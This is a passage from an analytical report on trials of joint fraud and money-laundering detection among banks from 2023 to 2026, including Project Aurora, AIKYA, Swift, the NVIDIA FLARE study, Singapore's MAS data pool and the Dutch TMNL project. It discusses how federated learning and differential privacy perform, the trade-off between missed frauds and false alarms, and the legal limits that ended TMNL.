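The other bank's signature confirms the amount and the date, but not whether the payment was fraudulent. Card fraud often leaves further evidence, such as the customer's complaint or a refund. An auditor could compare a random sample of labels with this evidence. If 5% of a bank's labels were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. Money-laundering labels, which are mostly suspicions, are harder to check. The auditor could confirm that an analyst had dismissed an alert, but usually not that the customer was innocent.

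## What trials among banks have shown, 2023 to 2026

Banks, regulators and technology companies have run several trials of joint detection of fraud and money laundering since 2023. The trials that reported how much they caught all used artificial payments. One trial in Singapore uses real payments, but it was still under way in mid-November 2026. No published account describes a test with a participant that cheated.

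| Trial | Banks | Payments | Coordinator | Protections | Cheating tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Aurora, 2023 | Simulated | Artificial | BIS Innovation Hub | Encryption and other privacy technologies | None reported | 60–75% of laundering caught, against under 25% |
| Project AIKYA | J.P. Morgan and BNY | Artificial | Server on a closed network | Federated learning only | No | Each bank's model learned the other's type of anomaly |
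| Swift, 2025 | 13 | Artificial | Swift | Federated learning and unnamed privacy technologies | None reported | "Twice as effective" on known frauds |
| NVIDIA and three banks, 2026 | Five, simulated | Artificial | Server in Nvidia's cloud | Federated learning, with differential privacy in some runs | No | F1 of 0.903, against 0.643 alone |
| Singapore, 2026 | Five | Real, from the past | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Hashed account numbers, restricted access, deletion at the end | None reported | Not yet published |

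### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, says its Nordic Centre, one of its several research centres, finished the first phase of Project Aurora in 2023 and planned a second. Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering* named Lucinity, an Icelandic software company, as the partner.

The researchers generated artificial domestic and international payments with laundering hidden among them. They trained algorithms to find the laundering from the viewpoints of a single institution, a whole country and several countries together. FinTech Global's *BIS Innovation Hub uses AI and data analytics* adds that they tried centralised, decentralised and hybrid ways of working together, both within a country and across borders. In a case like the cleaning firm's, a national view would include all three transfers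 if the banks were in one country, but only a cross-border view would include them all if Banks B and C were both abroad.

The joint methods detected 60% to 75% of the laundering, depending on how decentralised they were, according to Fintech Nexus. Current approaches, in which each institution works alone, averaged under 25%. Part of this gain may come from better algorithms rather than other institutions' data. Separating the two effects would require running the same network analysis on one bank's payments and on all the banks' payments combined. Detection rates also measure only recall, so the figures mean little without the number of false alarms.

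The BIS's London Centre followed with Project Hertha, which searched for crime patterns in a retail payment system using as few data points as possible. The BIS points out that such systems process transactions across many participants. The operator therefore already has part of the view across banks without any bank sending it new data, but it lacks what each bank knows about its own customers.

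### Project AIKYA

*Project AIKYA*, by Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues, describes a small trial of federated learning by J.P. Morgan and BNY. Each bank started with a neural network that it had trained alone on one type of anomaly. Bank 1's network had learned to detect payments made far from the payer's expected location, and Bank 2's had learned to detect large payments from accounts that were only hours or days old. Neither network did well on the other's type of anomaly.

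The banks then improved their models in rounds. When someone at a bank pressed a button marked "Share Insights", the bank's software sent the model's weights to a server. The server waited five minutes for the other bank's weights, averaged the two sets and returned the result. Each bank trained the averaged model further on its own data before the next round.

After the first round, both banks' models were worse at detecting both types of anomaly. They recovered over later rounds and detected both types well by the fourth. Upadhyay and colleagues explain that one round of averaging changed the weights but did not pass on enough knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the banks had trained their networks separately, since McMahan and colleagues found that averaging works badly when networks start from different random weights. A consortium should keep its old models in service until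 the shared one has passed each bank's tests.

The banks also needed a common scale for their data, which the team provided by giving both banks small artificial datasets that contained both types of anomaly. Upadhyay and colleagues say that securely working out the joint distribution is an open problem. For means and standard deviations, though, the banks could have used secret sharing to add up their sums, as described earlier.

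Between 25% and 35% of the payments in the training and test data were anomalous, which makes good precision easy to achieve. If 3,000 of 10,000 payments were frauds, a model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments would raise 2,700 correct alarms and 140 false ones, a precision of 0.95. If only 50 of the 10,000 were frauds, the same model would raise 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, a precision of 0.18.

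The trial took place on a closed network with trusted participants, although the foreword presents it as a demonstration for a "zero-trust environment", where nobody takes the other participants' honesty for granted. Upadhyay and colleagues chose these conditions because they considered the problems of zero trust unsolved. They used no privacy technology beyond federated learning, and secure aggregation would have achieved nothing with only two banks.

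They also did not decide who would own the finished model or how the banks would resolve disagreements over what a data field means. They expect the legal work to grow quickly with more members, and they suggest a standard agreement for joining.

### Swift's experiments

Swift's trial was larger. It had ten participating institutions when Swift announced it, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Standard Bank, and 13 by the time Swift reported the results in September 2025 (Swift, 2025). According to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*, the technology company Rhino Health was to supply the federated learning platform and the consultancy Capgemini to connect it to the participants' systems.

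In the first experiment, the banks checked one another's intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time, without training a model. In the second, they used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. This model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

Swift's announcements do not define "effective". The joint model may have caught 90% of frauds instead of 45%, or 10% instead of 5%. False alarms matter too. If one model catches 20 frauds with 100 false alarms and another catches 40 with 1,000, most banks would not want the second. It catches twice as many frauds, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are real frauds, is 0.04 instead of 0.17. The prize challenge, which also used artificial Swift data, avoided this problem by scoring models on precision at every level of recall.

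The result also depends on which bank served as the comparison. A small bank with few frauds has more to gain than a large one, but the announcements do not include separate results for each bank. In the JAM experiments, First Union benefited from the exchange and Chase did not, a difference that an average over the two would have hidden.

The protections are equally hard to assess. Google Cloud had promoted the project as combining federated learning with confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. In its longer account (2025), Swift reports results from federated learning combined with privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) but does not specify which ones were used.

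Swift has one advantage as a coordinator, which is that its members own it and already rely on it to carry their payment messages. They would still have to decide whether it should see their individual model updates, because a party that delivers messages reliably might also be curious about their contents.

Swift planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions. As of early December 2026, Swift does not appear to have announced the start of that phase or published any results from it.

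### Five simulated banks, each with its own frauds

The most detailed figures come from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada and the company DeepTempo. The researchers simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each. Between 0.50% and 0.60% of the payments were fraudulent, a rate far closer to real conditions than the one in AIKYA's data. The average payment ranged from about $25,000 at one bank to $1.8 million at another.

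The researchers created four types of fraud by changing ordinary payments according to fixed rules:

- The payer's phone connects to a mast far from the payer's address.
- An account opened minutes or hours earlier sends an unusually large amount.
- An account becomes active again after three to six months.
- An account has far more activity than is normal for its type.

No bank's training data contained all four. The banks trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. They used federated averaging for 20 rounds, and each bank made one pass through its data per round. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on each bank's data alone and on everyone's data pooled together.

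The average F1 score was 0.643 for banks that trained alone, 0.903 for federated averaging and 0.925 for pooled data. The federated model stabilised within three to five rounds and improved little after the tenth. FedProx also scored 0.903, and an optimiser on the server raised the score only to 0.905. Roth and colleagues explain that the banks' data had a similar structure, so their models did not drift far apart during local training.

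#### How the design enlarges the gain

A model cannot learn a type of fraud that is missing from its training data, and the researchers tested every model on all the types. This accounts for most of the difference between 0.643 and 0.903.

Suppose a bank has seen two of the four types of fraud. A model trained only on its own data has an F1 of 0.95 on those two and 0.35 on the others, an average of 0.65. The joint model scores 0.90 on every type, so its average is 0.25 higher, although it does slightly worse on the two types the bank had already seen.

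The average gives each fraud type equal weight, regardless of how common it is at the bank. If 95% of this bank's frauds belong to the two familiar types, the average for training alone, weighted by frequency, is about 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.92, and the bank would do better without the others. If thieves switch to the unfamiliar types until those types make up half of the bank's frauds, the figure drops to 0.65 and the bank badly needs the joint model. F1 scores do not average exactly like this, but the direction is right.

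On these assumptions, joint training helps protect a bank against frauds that other banks meet first. Its value depends on how often that happens and how quickly the shared model learns from it. Roth and colleagues similarly describe the main benefit as detecting new or rare types of fraud, but they acknowledge that the types would overlap more at real banks.

The rules made it easy to transfer knowledge between banks. In the artificial data, a normal account had been active within the past week, while a reactivated one had been idle for at least 90 days. A bank that had never seen this fraud could have caught nearly all of it if another bank had told it to check accounts idle for three months. Federated learning should be more useful for patterns that people cannot describe in a sentence, but this study did not test that.

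The comparison may also understate what a bank can do alone. Many banks use boosted decision trees and buy fraud scores from vendors that have seen other banks' cases. Roth and colleagues chose neural networks partly because federated averaging can combine their weights, and they did not train boosted trees for comparison.

#### The cost of privacy

In a second experiment, each bank trained with DP-SGD, the method of clipping and noise described earlier. Training for 100 rounds raised F1 without noise to 0.920. The third column below assumes that precision and recall are equal. The last column gives the highest success rate the guarantee allows an attacker guessing whether a payment was in the training data, ignoring the $\delta$ of 0.00001.

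| Privacy setting | F1 | Frauds missed out of 1,000 | Limit on attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.920 | 80 | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 50$ | 0.889 | 111 | almost 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.879 | 121 | 99.995% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.791 | 209 | 73% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 guarantees almost no privacy, although Roth and colleagues describe it as a strong formal guarantee. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the guarantee is meaningful, but the model misses more than twice as many frauds as it does without noise. Even then, the guarantee applies to single payments, so a customer with many payments gets much less protection.

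The loss is much greater than on the census data that Vero and colleagues used, where noise hardly changed accuracy. Fraud is rare, so each bank had only about 1,000 fraud cases to offset the noise. Banks with many more cases would probably lose less.

#### Honest banks only

Roth and colleagues did not test false updates and assumed that every participant was honest. They suggest that later work address this assumption with secure aggregation, but secure aggregation also hides false updates. To limit the damage from a dishonest bank, the banks would need something like the length proofs or filters described earlier, and a check on each bank's labels.

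The set-up also left out some of the distrust between real banks. All five simulated banks ran in Nvidia's cloud and sent their results to one monitoring server, which displayed how the model performed at each bank. This helps engineers notice a bank that has dropped out or has faulty data. In a real consortium, whoever ran the server would also see which banks were worst at catching fraud.

Roth and colleagues recommend a trial in "shadow mode", in which the model scores live payments but does not block any. A bank could then compare the model's alarms with those of its existing system at no risk to customers.

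### Singapore's central pool

Singapore, by contrast, is pooling banks' data. On 4 May 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, announced that it was combining past transactions from five banks to train models that detect scams. The government's technology agency and the police are also involved. According to the announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MAS provides the computing environment, limits access to authorised staff, monitors what happens there, and will delete all the data at the end.

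The banks' account numbers are hashed so that only the bank that contributed a number can identify it. Ordinary hashing would not achieve this, as explained earlier, but mixing a secret key into each hash would, as long as the people who analyse the data do not have the key. MAS mentions cryptographic protection but does not describe it. For a model to follow money between banks, an account needs the same code in every bank's records. People can sometimes recognise a customer from a pattern of payments, even without a name or number.

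Most of the problems in the earlier sections are easier to solve once the records are in one place. An analyst can compare both banks' entries for the same transfer and see how much data each bank has supplied. Banks have no model updates to hide or falsify, and nobody has to prove that a remote computer ran the right program. The police may also know which payments customers have reported as scams, which could help correct the labels.

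In exchange, the banks have to trust MAS and its staff with their customers' payment records. MAS already regulates them, so this is probably easier than trusting a competitor or a small vendor. But a break-in at MAS could expose the customers of all five banks, whereas a break-in at one member of a federated consortium would expose mainly that bank's records.

Outside experts welcomed the exercise. *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning* (Soh, 2026) quotes a PwC partner who expects the pooled data to reveal patterns that no single institution could see. That is plausible, but by 18 November 2026 there were no published results. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the exercise was still under way, and that MAS would begin a design study in early 2027 on how to govern and run a larger system. The aim is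 to detect scams across the whole industry, according to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026).

The larger system will raise problems that the exercise avoids. MAS can promise to delete everything because it needs only a fixed set of past payments, but a permanent system would continually need new ones. It would also have to be fast, since stolen money can pass through several banks within minutes. Tests on past payments do not show whether a warning would arrive before the money had gone.

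### COSMIC and other services in use

Singapore's banks share some information through COSMIC, which MAS opened in April 2024 with six major banks. A bank that sees warning signs about a customer can ask other banks about that customer or alert them, but COSMIC does not train a model. CNA's *Alvin Tan on role of COSMIC* (2026) reports that the first phase covered three areas, including the misuse of companies and of trade finance.

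MAS credits the platform with helping banks uncover suspicious networks, file more reports of suspicious transactions and close a significant number of accounts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). These results are encouraging but hard to measure, because a closed account may have belonged to a launderer or to an innocent customer with unusual habits. Banks that share suspicions can also repeat one another's mistakes, though the platform has safeguards against dropping customers too readily. Over two years, MAS plans to admit more large banks and cover more types of crime.

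*Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (CNA, September 2026) describes an operation in which Singapore's police and banks sent more than 3,300 text messages to over 2,700 customers who seemed to be falling for scams. The estimated S$46 million in averted losses comes to about S$17,000 per customer, although nobody knows how much these people would have sent without the warning. The operation shows what banks can gain by acting together, but it is not evidence for joint training.

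Major banks in Britain have pooled data about fraudulent applications through a syndicate that the company Jaywing started in 2004, according to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025). Like COSMIC and the German platform described earlier, the syndicate shares records or warnings. No group of competing banks appears to have published measured results from a jointly trained model in daily use.

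### Why the Dutch banks stopped

Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), the most ambitious joint monitoring project in Europe, ended for legal reasons. Five Dutch banks, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank, founded it in 2020. TMNL combined their business customers' payments under pseudonyms, searched for money laundering that no single bank could detect, and sent the banks alerts. Three of the banks had also worked with TNO on the encrypted PageRank calculation, but TMNL instead pooled the payment records.

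The Dutch government proposed a law to expand joint monitoring and put it on a firmer legal basis. The Dutch data protection authority objected that this would amount to mass surveillance by banks, since nearly all the payments would be those of people under no suspicion. In 2024, the EU adopted its new anti-money-laundering regulation. Article 75 limits sharing mainly to customers who appear to pose a higher risk, and the banks began to wind TMNL down.

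This limit removes much of the reason for monitoring payments jointly. Each company in the cleaning firm's circle looks ordinary to its own bank, so no bank would have grounds to share the company's payments.

Encryption might have answered some of the objections, because it would have let the banks search for such circles without showing anyone the payments. It would not have settled whether the banks were allowed to search everyone's payments. Singapore passed a law for COSMIC before the platform opened, whereas the Dutch banks built their system while politicians were still arguing about what it would be allowed to do.
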